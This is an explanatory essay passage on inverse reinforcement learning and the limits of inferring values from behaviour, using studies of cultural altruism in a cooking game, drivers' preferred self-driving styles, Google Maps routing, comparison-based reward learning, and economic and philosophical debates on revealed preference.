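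| Training data | Weight on the other agent having money | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking trips only | 0 | 0% |
| White players | 0.08 | 4% |
| Latino players | 0.27 | 13.5% |
| Sharing trips only | 1 | 50% |

The Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one, even when the researchers changed the length of the game and the odds of a large expense. Agents tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had run out.

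This result follows almost directly from the weights. The researchers converted by hand "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource". An agent with a weight of 0.27 on the other's money will give more than one with a weight of 0.08. No people played the donation game, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's generosity carries over from onions to money. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this, and mention research by Cronk in which Maasai men played an economic game differently when it was presented as a local gift-giving tradition.

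### The effect of being helped

Players who had received onions in Round 2 shared about twice as many in Round 3 as in Round 1 (p < 0.0001), while those who had received none hardly changed (p = 0.44). This is the experiment's strongest evidence about what causes sharing, because players were randomly assigned to receive help or not, whereas the Latino and White players may have differed in many ways besides culture. Everyone had experienced the long walk in Round 2, so learning how hard the other cook's job was did not by itself make people share more.

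One minute of being helped seems to have mattered at least as much as group membership. If players started from the overall average of 0.18, doubling would add 0.18, compared with a gap of 0.10 between the groups. In standard deviations, that gap was about 0.42, and Oliveira and colleagues report a change of 0.28 from Round 1 to Round 3. If the 0.28 includes players who received no help, the change among helped players would be about 0.56.

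An IRL program would model this as a change in what people want. If the published rates are shares of onions, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 gives a difference in value of 0.66 for the gap between the groups, and 0.94 for a doubling from 0.18 to 0.36. It seems more likely that the players felt they owed a favour, or had learned that people use the bridge, than that their values changed that much in a minute.

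The difference between the Latino and White players was statistically significant only in Round 1. Latino players still tended to share more in Round 3, so the gap may not have closed, but the experiment provides little evidence that it lasts. An agent that keeps learning from the people around it, as Oliveira and colleagues propose, would need to distinguish a lasting value from the effect of the last few minutes.

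### One reward for 110 people

The Latino-trained agent has a single reward learned from 110 people. The players shared an average of about 0.24 onions per soup, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the same average, the standard deviation would be close to 0 if every player shared about one onion for every four soups, and about 0.43 if 24 players in 100 shared one onion per soup and the others shared none. The players clearly differed, so an agent that behaves like the average would be too generous for some of them and too selfish for others.

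*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats this as a case of hidden context, meaning something that affects people's judgements but isn't in the data the program learns from. Here, it is who is playing. A single reward learned from many people has to combine their preferences, even if nobody has decided how.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* instead lets people's preferences determine the groups. Its method scores a set of groups by how accurately each person's group predicts that person's preferences, and by how much the groups differ from one another. "Latino" and "White" would probably do badly on both measures, because the labels explain so little of the variation in sharing.

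Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, suggests in a University of Washington article (2025) that a company could adjust its model to a culture's values before deploying it there. That might be better than using a single set of values for everyone, but a user's ethnic group alone would reveal very little about how generous that user is.

### Why someone might leave an onion

Oliveira and colleagues asked players about their age, gender, education and politics, but not about their values. They acknowledge that they measured only behaviour, without examining what players believed about the other cook or intended towards it. (Joseph (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, writes that the data came from people making explicit value judgements, but the study deliberately avoided these.)

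A player might give away onions because they care about the other cook, or because they think it unfair that one kitchen is so much worse. Oliveira and colleagues say that the learned reward may partly reflect fairness. Changing the scores could separate the two motives. A player who only wants a fair contest should stop giving onions once the other cook is ahead, but one who wants to help might continue.

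Players' beliefs about their partner also affect how much they help. A player who suspects that the other cook is a program has little reason to help it, however generous they are with people. If one group was more suspicious than the other, that group would appear less altruistic.

Players may also have shared because saying no felt rude. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, studied the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide $10 with another. About a third of participants accepted $9 to leave the game quietly, with nothing for the other person. If they had stayed, they could have kept all $10, or kept $9 and given away $1, so neither greed nor generosity explains their choice. They seem to have wanted to avoid the situation. In the cooking game, players couldn't leave and the program repeatedly asked for help, so some may have helped because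 they felt obliged to respond. Letting players give up a few points to block the view of the other kitchen would show how many wanted to avoid being asked.

Confusion is another possible explanation. In public-goods games, people choose how much of their money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that most participants showed confusion about the payoffs when playing with computerised partners, and that most said they wanted to make as much money as possible.

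Researchers still disagree about how much confusion matters. A different team led by Wang concluded that it could not explain cooperation, because only 2.5% to 4% of people misunderstood the game after passing a compulsory quiz. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that 74% of people in one of those experiments then got another comprehension question wrong. The cooking game is easier to understand, and players first had to complete a tutorial. However, it taught them how to move and cook, not what counted as doing well, and in the commercial version of Overcooked the cooks are on the same team.

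Helping also cost players no money, because they received a fixed payment, about $2 for ten minutes on the main recruitment site, however many soups they made. Oliveira and colleagues note that this may have made the groups look more different than they would with money at stake. The fixed payment also affects what the learned weights mean. The weight on the other cook is relative to the weight on the player's own soup, so a player who doesn't care about points can look generous without giving up anything they value.

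### Watching people with several partners

Some of these explanations would be easier to separate if people played with different partners. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model a player's reward as their own enjoyment plus an altruism level λ times the other player's enjoyment:

R₁ = r₁ + λ₁r₂

A negative λ describes someone who wants the other player to do badly. If leaving an onion on the bridge has a value of 0.27, the player may care about a partner who badly needs onions, or may enjoy using the bridge. If the partner doesn't need onions, a player who cares about the partner should stop leaving them there, but one who enjoys using the bridge should continue.

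Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that observing each player in two sufficiently different groups can identify λ and the player's own reward, up to a constant. They then simulated three slightly spiteful cooks who worked in pairs. On a scale where 1 means random guessing, the error in estimated altruism fell from 0.076 with recordings of one pair to 0.008 with the same number of recordings divided among all three pairs. The error in the cooks' own rewards fell from 0.225 to 0.016.

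This is a promising design for experiments with people, but the model assumes that each person has one fixed level of altruism towards everyone and that players know what the others enjoy. The players who shared twice as much after receiving help don't fit the first assumption very well.

### Learning from conduct instead of judgements

Oliveira and colleagues contrast their approach with projects that ask people for explicit moral judgements, such as the Moral Machine experiment, which posed dilemmas about what a self-driving car should do. They argue that children absorb much of their culture by observing and interacting with others. Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist and co-author, told the University of Washington that children's values are more "caught" than "taught".

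There is a good case for learning values from what people do rather than what they say. A player loses points by giving away an onion, but not by claiming to be generous. People may also follow norms that they would struggle to put into words. But people also behave in ways they would rather not pass on. Oliveira and colleagues warn that an agent could learn prejudice or discrimination if these are common in the group it observes, and suggest filtering what it learns and does according to the law or the principles of its society. Observed behaviour can't determine what to filter out, so the system would still depend on people's explicit judgements.

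Asking for judgements could also make the learned reward more accurate. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* warns that rewards learned from behaviour may identify the actions that best serve a value but fail to rank the others. In the cooking game, researchers could show players two recorded rounds and ask which was more helpful, then which they would rather have played. A player who gave away three onions might say that one would have been enough.

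## Drivers who prefer a car that does not drive as they do

A self-driving car that obeys every traffic law can still follow the car ahead closely or hang back, and take corners briskly or gently. Engineers have proposed using IRL to learn these choices from the owner's driving, which assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption in a simulator in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*

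The researchers compared how people drove with how the same people wanted to be driven, rather than using IRL. Any gap they found would therefore remain even if an algorithm described the driving perfectly.

### A ride in your own driving

Fifteen students, most of them aged 18 to 24, drove a 9.6-mile simulated route using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. The route contained 14 tasks, such as overtaking a slow car or turning left at a traffic light. On a later day, the students rode as passengers through six of the tasks, which the researchers had combined into four tests. In each test, they experienced four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. They rated every ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

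Participants did not know that one of the driving styles was their own. In pilot sessions, people had recognised their own driving from its quirks, such as stopping too early because the brake was stiff. To prevent this, Basu and colleagues adjusted the brake and steering, changed the scenery and the other cars, and shuffled the tasks and styles. They also smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble on the expressway without changing the distances between cars.

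To compare the styles, the researchers calculated a defensiveness score from two to five features per test, such as the distance to the car ahead or the speed in a turn. They put the features on a common scale, reversed the sign of the speeds so that a higher number meant more caution, and averaged them. A driver with adjusted values of 0.8 for braking distance, 0.4 for speed at the junction and −0.3 for speed in the turn would score 0.3. The score gives every feature equal weight, but passengers may care about some features more than others.

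### What the students preferred

Nine of the 15 students preferred a driving style other than their own in at least one test, and overall the preferred styles were more defensive than the students' own (p = 0.012). The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the statistical test treats about 60 preferences from only 15 people as independent.

The other six seem to have rated their own style highest, or joint highest, in all four tests. Ignoring ties, someone choosing at random would do that once in 256 attempts. Some people evidently like their own driving style, even when they don't know it is theirs.

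In each test, between 80% and 93% of the students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. How defensively students thought they drove had a correlation of 0.86 with the defensiveness of the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with how defensively they actually drove. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, then of two students, the one who thinks of their own driving as more defensive is actually the more defensive driver about 63% of the time. One student, riding in a replay of their own driving, said the car left more room than they would have.

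Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive. The correlation of 0.86 could also arise if students who enjoyed a ride then assumed that it resembled their own driving, as they gave both ratings in the same interview.

The preference for more caution was significant in only two of the four tests. In the first test, where the car overtook a slow vehicle and moved back, the preferred style was on average more aggressive than the students' own. Several students had left more room there than the supposedly defensive car did, so the styles on offer may explain this result. With only four styles to compare, the study can't show how people would ideally like to be driven. The simulator didn't move, so nobody felt the braking, and a small group of young students may not represent drivers in general.

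### Why a driver and a passenger might disagree

Suppose someone follows the car ahead at a gap of 1.5 seconds, but as a passenger prefers a gap of 2 seconds.

This person may want different things as a driver and as a passenger. A driver knows when the car is about to brake, while a passenger has to trust that it will. Basu and colleagues mention earlier research in which people who weren't in control preferred lower speeds. If this is the explanation, IRL could recover the reward behind the person's driving exactly, and it would still be the wrong reward for the car. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because the person is driving in all of them.

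Motion sickness matters much more to passengers than to drivers. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a simulated passenger whose score is the car's speed, minus 2 times its forward acceleration or braking, minus 3 times its sideways acceleration, minus 4 times a predicted level of sickness. A driver who rarely feels sick at the wheel would give IRL almost no evidence about the weight on sickness. In *When the Environment Becomes the Interface* (2026), a study of lighting and scents in the cabin, every participant also described wanting a different atmosphere as a passenger. One said that coloured lighting would be distracting at the wheel but that they would definitely want it when the car was driving.

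The person may also be wrong about their own driving. Someone who thinks they leave a 2-second gap, but actually leaves 1.5 seconds, may ask for a car that drives like them and be unhappy with the result. IRL would have described their driving correctly, and the mistake would be in their request. It isn't obvious what they would want once they knew their actual gap. Some people would ask for 1.5 seconds after all, and others would resolve to drive more carefully.

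A third possibility is that the person aims for a 2-second gap but reacts late or loses concentration, and ends up at 1.5. An algorithm that doesn't allow for this would infer that the person likes short gaps. Here a better behaviour model could, in principle, recover the right reward from the driving alone, much as Reddy and colleagues explained crashes in the lander game by players' false beliefs about its physics.

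The study can't separate these explanations, and more than one may be true of the same driver. A follow-up could tell people their measured gap and let them drive again. Drivers who had been falling short of their own aim would probably try to widen the gap, while those who want a different gap as a passenger would probably keep to 1.5 seconds when driving and still ask for 2 when being driven.

### Trust in the car

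Later studies mostly agree that people do not always want a car to drive as they do, and several suggest that the gap between the two driving styles depends on trust. *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?* (Craig and Nojoumian, 2021) reports a Florida Atlantic University survey that asked 352 people about their own driving and about how a self-driving car should drive. The researchers scored each answer 0 if it was cautious, 0.5 if moderate and 1 if aggressive, then averaged the six answers on each topic. People scored 0.482 for their own driving and 0.381 for the car they wanted, roughly the difference if everyone moved one of the six answers one step towards caution. The difference was larger for women (0.470 and 0.336) than for men (0.497 and 0.439).

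Craig and Nojoumian found no significant difference for people who said they trusted self-driving cars. In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023) found something similar. They asked 103 people to imagine various roads, weather and traffic, and to say how fast they would drive and how fast they would want the car to go. On average, people wanted the car to go slightly slower than they would. Those who trusted automated cars least wanted a lower speed than their own, while those who trusted them most wanted nearly the same speed.

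This pattern fits the idea that passengers want extra caution because they aren't in control. If people only misjudged their own driving, or drove worse than they meant to, it would be harder to see why trust in the car mattered. But neither study followed anyone as their trust grew, and people who trust automation may also differ from others in many other ways.

Both studies also relied on people's descriptions of their own driving, and Basu and colleagues give us reason to doubt such descriptions. The results conflict somewhat, since the students in the simulator preferred the style they thought was theirs, whereas the people in the survey described their own driving as more aggressive than the driving they wanted. Perhaps people know that they exceed the speed limit but can't recognise their own driving when they are passengers.

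The closest later test in a simulator is *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), which examined the car's position in its lane. Most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic, and only some preferred a style like their own. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing* (2018), drivers preferred a system whose lane changes were quite different from theirs, but they may have liked it because it also spared them from intervening.

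*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (2017) seems to contradict this, but its reported figures are inconsistent. When 20 drivers chose a comfortable speed, they averaged 99.0 km/h at the wheel and 95.7 km/h with the automation on, which the study reports as no significant difference. The two speeds had a correlation of 0.89, so a person's own driving speed closely predicted the speed they wanted from the car. But with that correlation and standard errors of 1.64 and 1.41, the 3.3 km/h difference should be more than four times its own standard error, which would be clearly significant. These drivers may therefore also have wanted the car to go a little slower than they drove themselves.

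Their results suggest that a workable compromise is to start from someone's own driving and then adjust it, though the adjustment probably can't be the same for everyone. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajednia, Akash et al., 2022) found that preferences in a simulator depended on both the situation and trust. *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat et al., 2022) used a simulator that moves, which removes one weakness of the earlier study, and found that thrill-seekers rated an aggressive style as more natural.

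Results may differ again on real roads. In *Want a Ride?*, Del Re, Sauer and colleagues (2024) observed 12 people in an automated car and found that the participants' attitudes to automation didn't affect how often they intervened or where they looked. The researchers warn against relying on studies without field tests. That warning is fair, but a study of 12 people would probably detect only a very strong link.

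### Routes that people choose for themselves

Google Maps has a much easier version of the problem because its users still drive the routes it suggests, so the people it learns from and the people it advises are all drivers. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) trained on 110 million trips, whereas Ziebart and colleagues used data from 25 taxi drivers. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still called it the largest published real-world application of IRL.

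*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports a 16% to 24% improvement in "route quality", meaning the percentage of trips in which the driver's route was exactly the one suggested (the route match rate). For cars worldwide, the rate rose from 42.8% with Google's hand-tuned method to 49.6%, an increase of about 7 percentage points, or 16% of the starting figure. The 24% is for two-wheelers such as mopeds, for which there was no worldwide data. Their rate rose from about 45% to 56% in nine test cities. Neither figure shows that journeys became shorter or that drivers were happier with them.

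An exact match is also a strict standard, since a route that differs by one side street counts as a complete failure. The worldwide figure for cars rose only from 69% to 72% when measured by how much the two routes overlap.

The results from the nine cities show where the improvement came from.

| Method | Exact matches, cars |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
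| IRL with a weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| IRL with a separate reward for every road segment | 49.3% |
| Separate rewards plus a neural network | 50.3% |

Most of the gain required giving each road segment its own adjustable reward. Such a reward can show that drivers use a road more than its length and speed limit would suggest, but not why. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which is almost never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the program learned a large reward for that segment. The reward improved the suggested route by correcting for the map's error, but it isn't evidence that drivers valued the road itself.

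The drivers were also using the app's navigation during these trips, so some will have taken a road because they were following its directions. Others may not have known a better route. Barnes and colleagues removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, but acknowledge that the program will still learn some rewards that don't reflect users' "true latent preferences".

An error about motives in the learned reward matters less when suggesting routes than when controlling a self-driving car. A driver who dislikes the suggested route can ignore it, and the next trip becomes evidence against it. A passenger who dislikes how closely a self-driving car follows the one ahead provides no such evidence unless someone asks.

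### Adding comparisons to demonstrations

The obvious way to find out how people want a car to drive is to show them two ways of driving and let them choose. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) do this in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. They cite the finding that people want a car to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves as one reason not to rely on demonstrations alone. Each choice reveals only which of two options is better, so they use a demonstration to narrow down the possible rewards and comparisons to choose among those that remain.

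The method starts by treating all sets of weights *w* as equally likely. A demonstration with feature totals Φ then changes their probabilities according to

P(w | demonstration) ∝ exp(β w·Φ)

where w·Φ is the demonstration's total reward under those weights. After each comparison, the program multiplies the probability of each *w* by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, and rescales so that everything adds up to 1. It calculates that chance with the Boltzmann rule, as in learning from ranked demonstrations.

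Suppose there are only two candidate rewards, hurried and cautious, and after watching someone drive, the program gives the hurried reward a probability of 80%. It then shows the person two rides. The faster ride is better by 1 unit under the hurried reward, and the gentler ride is better by 1 unit under the cautious reward. With β = 1, a person with the cautious reward would pick the gentler ride 73% of the time, and a person with the hurried reward would pick it 27% of the time. If the person picks the gentler ride, the probability of the cautious reward rises from 20% to 40%. A second choice of the gentler ride raises it to 65%, and a third to 83%.

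Comparisons can therefore overturn what the demonstration suggested, but more of them are needed if the program gives the demonstration too much weight. If the program had initially assigned a 99.9% probability to the hurried reward, the person would have had to choose the gentler ride seven times in a row before the cautious reward became more likely.

Palan and colleagues tested the method with 15 people and a robot arm that had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person taught the arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and ordinary Bayesian IRL, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They then watched the arm work in a new arrangement. They thought the arm trained with comparisons did the task better, and would rather use that system again (p = 0.02 for both).

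Many participants had found the arm hard to steer, which put the system that relied on demonstrations at a disadvantage. In several cases, that system also gave so much weight to avoiding the block that the arm did not move toward the goal when the block was closer. People did not find the comparisons significantly easier, partly because the program took about 45 seconds to produce each one.

The experimenters chose the goal, so the study shows that comparisons helped people convey an instruction to a robot, but not that comparisons would reveal how someone wants to be driven. No one taught the robot arm with comparisons alone, so the evidence that the demonstration helps comes from simulations. In a simulated driving task, one demonstration and 10 comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons without a demonstration.

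### Choosing what to ask

The choice of questions makes a large difference. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that has only learned that its owner likes to merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour. The car might ask whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1, which would split the possibilities in half, but no human could answer it reliably. Bıyık and colleagues proved that the method Palan and colleagues used to pick questions can give its highest score to a choice between two identical options, because the program can't predict the answer.

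Their alternative scores a question by the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's. If the two options are identical, both are completely unsure, so each has 1 bit of uncertainty and the question scores 0. A choice between merging at 20 and merging at 30 might leave the program just as unsure but be easy for the person, so it would score close to 1.

Participants found the new questions easier (p < 0.005) in tests with 15 people on two simulated tasks, one of them driving, and 12 people on the robot arm. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the resulting behaviour (p < 0.05). However, the researchers had first asked everyone to rank the task's features to encourage consistent answers, so a passenger who has never thought about following distances may be less consistent.

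Bıyık and colleagues also proved that asking for demonstrations first yields at least as much information as asking for them last, because the program can use them to choose better questions. The proof assumes that the demonstrations and the answers come from the same reward. If people want different things as drivers and as passengers, that assumption is false, and a demonstration could lead the program to ask about the wrong range of styles.

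### What comparisons can still get wrong

Poor demonstrations do harm even when the reward stays the same. In the simulated version of the robot task, starting with three demonstrations worked worse than starting with one, because the three were of low quality and made the program confident in the wrong weights. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) describes a method with a similar risk for cars. It combines a passenger's comparisons with those of a virtual decision-maker built from recordings of human driving. In simulation this sped up learning and made the rides during learning more pleasant, but passengers may not want a car to drive the way people do in the recordings.

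Comparisons also can't add a feature that the program doesn't measure. Both robot-arm studies assume that the researcher already knows which features matter. If a passenger rejects rides that make them feel sick, and the program measures only speed and distance, it may infer that they dislike speed. The car would then drive slowly on a straight road where the passenger would have been happy to go faster.

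Watching a ride on a screen is also a poor substitute for being in the car. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) propose a method for people who wear assistive devices and compare two settings after trying both. Their program learns how the settings affect the wearer, such as the effort of moving, and how much the wearer cares about each effect. A car could do the same with braking forces and motion sickness. So far Park and Collins have tested the method only on simulated users, whose responses could change as they got used to the device.

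Preferences may also change. The usual update treats every answer as evidence about one fixed reward, so answers that a nervous passenger gave in the first week would still count against a faster style long after the passenger had come to trust the car. A program could give old answers less weight, but it would need to keep asking questions. It would also need to ask about different situations, since the students in the simulator preferred a car more cautious than their own driving in one overtaking test but not in the other.

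## Choices, temporary goals and considered values

Suppose an algorithm correctly finds that the player in the online game joins team quests because company attracts them, measures that attraction exactly, and accounts for every slip and false belief. The player might still not value company. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1930s about how much a choice reveals about what a person values, and most of their arguments also apply to learned rewards.

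### Preferences as patterns of choice

Economists once explained purchases by utility, which nobody could measure. In 1938, Paul Samuelson set out to replace it with conditions on observable choices. The best known is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who picks x when y is available should never pick y when x is available. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces what followed. In 1950, Houthakker showed that somewhat stronger conditions give the same predictions about demand as a utility function does. In 1967, Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of choices, so the approach Samuelson had meant to replace utility could be used to calculate it.

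Beck separates these tools from two bolder claims. One is that economists should use only choices as evidence. The other is that a preference is just a pattern in choices, so there is no hidden state that choices could fail to reveal.

The weak axiom is so strict that the quest player breaks it by taking a team quest one evening and a solo quest the next. Good manners can also lead someone to break it. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses Sen's example of a guest who leaves the last apple on the table for others but would happily take one if there were two. An economist can make these choices consistent by treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options, but has to know about manners to think of doing so.

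### Commitment

*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) distinguishes two ways of caring about other people. Someone acts from sympathy if they help a person whose suffering upsets them, so that helping makes them feel better too. Someone acts from commitment if they do what they think is right while expecting to be worse off for it.

Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since the small one is what he got. The first boy would have chosen the small apple out of politeness, although he wanted the large one. An algorithm that learned from his choice would assign the small apple a higher reward, and a machine that pursued this reward for him would give him the small apple every time. A machine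 could similarly misjudge what a cook in Overcooked wants if the cook leaves onions on the bridge out of duty.

Sen objected that economists use one ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what ought to happen and actual choices. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) explains his alternative, which was to rank the rankings themselves. The quest player might have one ranking based on enjoyment, with solo quests first, and another based on loyalty to the guild, with team quests first. The player could act on enjoyment most evenings and still wish to be someone who acts on loyalty, but a record of quests can show at most which ranking the player acts on.

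Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, restates the view from his 2012 book, *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, that people cannot choose against their preferences. He defines preferences to include everything that affects a choice, including moral commitments, except beliefs and constraints. By this definition, the polite boy prefers the small apple. The definition suits IRL, because the algorithm also puts into the reward whatever its behaviour model doesn't explain. But it makes preferences a weaker guide to values. Hausman says that a preference ranking of this kind may rest on a whim and "might collapse upon more careful reflection".

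### Belief, and a defence of revealed preference

Hausman's main objection to revealed preference theory is that choices also depend on beliefs. He borrows an example from Guala in which Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences, so a preference can't simply be a choice.

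People also have preferences about things that no individual gets to choose. A voter chooses how to vote, but does so because of a preference about who wins. IRL handles this better than the strictest revealed preference theory because its reward can depend on outcomes, and it models separately how actions lead to them. It still has to assume or infer what the person believes.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that beliefs matter but puts them into the description of the options. On this view, Tony chose Bella Napoli from a list without Vesuvio on it, so we can't infer from his choice how he ranks the two. Beck sets out Thoma's two rules. The description must fit what the person believes about the options, and it must include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the choice. Preferences can then remain patterns of choice, and economists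 can ignore the psychology that produces them. This is attractive if psychologists disagree about that psychology, or if the chooser is a committee.

Hausman replies that, on this account, Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice, although nobody watching them could tell. Beck makes the deeper objection that knowing which features would change someone's choice already means knowing what motivates them, so the second rule reintroduces motives without calling them that.

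An example from Thoma, which Beck reuses, shows why this matters. Someone drinks coffee on ordinary mornings and tea before important meetings. An economist who sees only the ordinary mornings will conclude that the person prefers coffee to tea. This ranking fits those mornings perfectly, but it misdescribes what motivates the person and will wrongly predict coffee before an important meeting.

Another common complaint is that "she chose it because she preferred it" explains nothing if preferring just means choosing. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2020) answers that an explanation can work by bringing many facts under one pattern, without naming a cause. That seems right for some purposes. A single set of weights that accounts for thousands of taxi routes helps us understand those routes, whatever the drivers were thinking.

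Revealed preference theory is therefore still useful for testing whether choices are consistent, summarising them compactly, and forecasting new ones where beliefs and circumstances stay much the same. Thoma defends only these uses, since the argument concerns a technical term in economics. That defence does not support describing the inferred preference as a motive, and still less as a value.

### Welfare when people make mistakes

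Economists also use preferences to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) examines how economists can do this when people's choices conflict, without imposing their own idea of what is good for people.

One approach is to model the mistakes and remove them. In 2001, Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted a model of choice under risk that includes loss aversion, then calculated what the same person would choose without it. Suppose someone turns down a coin toss that would win them $15 or lose them $10. If losses count double, the bet is worth ½ × 15 − ½ × 2 × 10 = −2.5, so the person refuses. Without the doubling, it is worth +2.5, and the economist concludes that the person would be better off accepting. But the person may hate losing money, and the refusal looks the same whether loss aversion is a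 mistake or part of what they care about.

Thoma places Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin in the same group. Their approach is strongest when one of the possible explanations for a choice is hard to believe. Suppose that after three heads in a row, someone would rather have $10 if the next toss is tails than $11 if it is heads. With a fair coin, this costs them 50 cents on average. Either they wrongly think that tails has become more likely, or money is worth more to them when a coin lands on tails. Almost everyone would accept the first explanation, and an economist who does can correct the mistake without overriding anything the person cares about. But the choice alone doesn't rule out the second explanation, so the economist has to assume that how a coin lands doesn't change how much the person values money.

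In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel rank options directly from a person's choices, without reconstructing a hidden preference. They discard only clear mistakes, such as a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoiding mince pie because they wrongly believe it contains meat. Among the remaining choices, they count x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If a cafeteria customer takes chocolate or a banana depending on which comes first in the line, neither counts as better, and the economist should not try to rank them.

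This approach is admirably cautious, but it can leave little basis for ranking the options. The quest player sometimes chose each kind of quest when both were available, so neither ranks above the other unless some of those choices were mistakes. The Boltzmann rule favours team quests only by treating the 27 solo evenings as noise, and Bernheim and Rangel would first want evidence that those solo choices were mistakes. Even a clear ranking would not show what makes the player happy, because their framework defines welfare by choice instead of well-being, as Bernheim explains elsewhere.

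Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the whole effort to purify preferences. In Thoma's account of the critique, preference purification treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. Many IRL methods for biased people have the same structure, with a tidy reward inside a faulty planner. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the reward and planner can't be separated by observing behaviour. Sugden objects that there may be no tidy inner preference to find.

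Thoma presents a dilemma about purified preferences. If people are supposed to have them already, the claim is psychologically unrealistic, because it implies that every inconsistent choice goes against the chooser's own better judgement. If they are what people would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what people care about now. Someone who knew everything might lose all desire to read, but that is no reason to deny books to people who don't know everything. Thoma proposes starting from the desires that people do have about features of the options, such as wanting food that is sweet and free of meat, and treating preferences as conclusions that people reason their way to, sometimes badly. An algorithm would then need to know the reasons behind a choice as well as the choice.

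### Wanting without liking

A person can also strongly want something without enjoying it once they have it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, the motivation that makes an animal work for something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. Researchers can measure liking in rats from their facial reactions, because rats, like human babies, lick when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter.

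In 2000, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. In separate sessions, the rats learned that a cue signaled free sugar. The researchers then injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in motivation. The lever produced nothing during the test, so fresh rewards could not explain the pressing. When the cue appeared, the rats pressed much more after amphetamine than after a dummy injection. But when the researchers put sugar solution into the rats' mouths, the drug did not increase their signs of pleasure.

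An IRL program given data on the lever presses would infer that sugar had a higher reward for the drugged rats. This would be right about what drove the pressing but wrong about how much the rats enjoyed the sugar. Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that addiction in people works partly this way, with people coming to want a drug more without enjoying it more. A notification that makes someone open a game they no longer enjoy could be a milder case, though an experiment on rats can't establish that.

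The distinction also affects how to interpret the brain study of the highway game, which compared learned rewards with activity in the striatum, a region that includes the nucleus accumbens. A match could mean that the algorithm had found what the drivers wanted at that moment, whether or not they liked it.

Liking also differs from valuing. Someone may hate every minute of marathon training and still be glad to have done it. An algorithm that learned from facial expressions would be as wrong about that runner as one that learned from lever presses would be about the rats.

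### Goals that last as long as the game

A person with a temporary goal may sincerely want something, pursue it well and have no regrets, and still not value it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains such goals in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), building on Bernard Suits's idea that playing a game means voluntarily taking on unnecessary obstacles.

Nguyen describes two kinds of player. Achievement players want to win, either for the sake of winning or for what it brings. Striving players adopt the goal of winning so that they can experience the struggle. They try as hard as anyone during the game, but can drop the goal afterwards without feeling they have lost anything important. Nguyen's clearest evidence is what he calls stupid games, such as Twister. The best part of Twister is falling over, but it is only funny if everyone was trying to stay up.

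A method that learned from people playing Twister would correctly infer that they want to stay upright, but a machine that held them up would spoil the game. Similarly, the program that helped volunteers land a simulated craft was useful to them because their task was to land, but someone playing Lunar Lander at home might be playing for the difficulty that the program removes.

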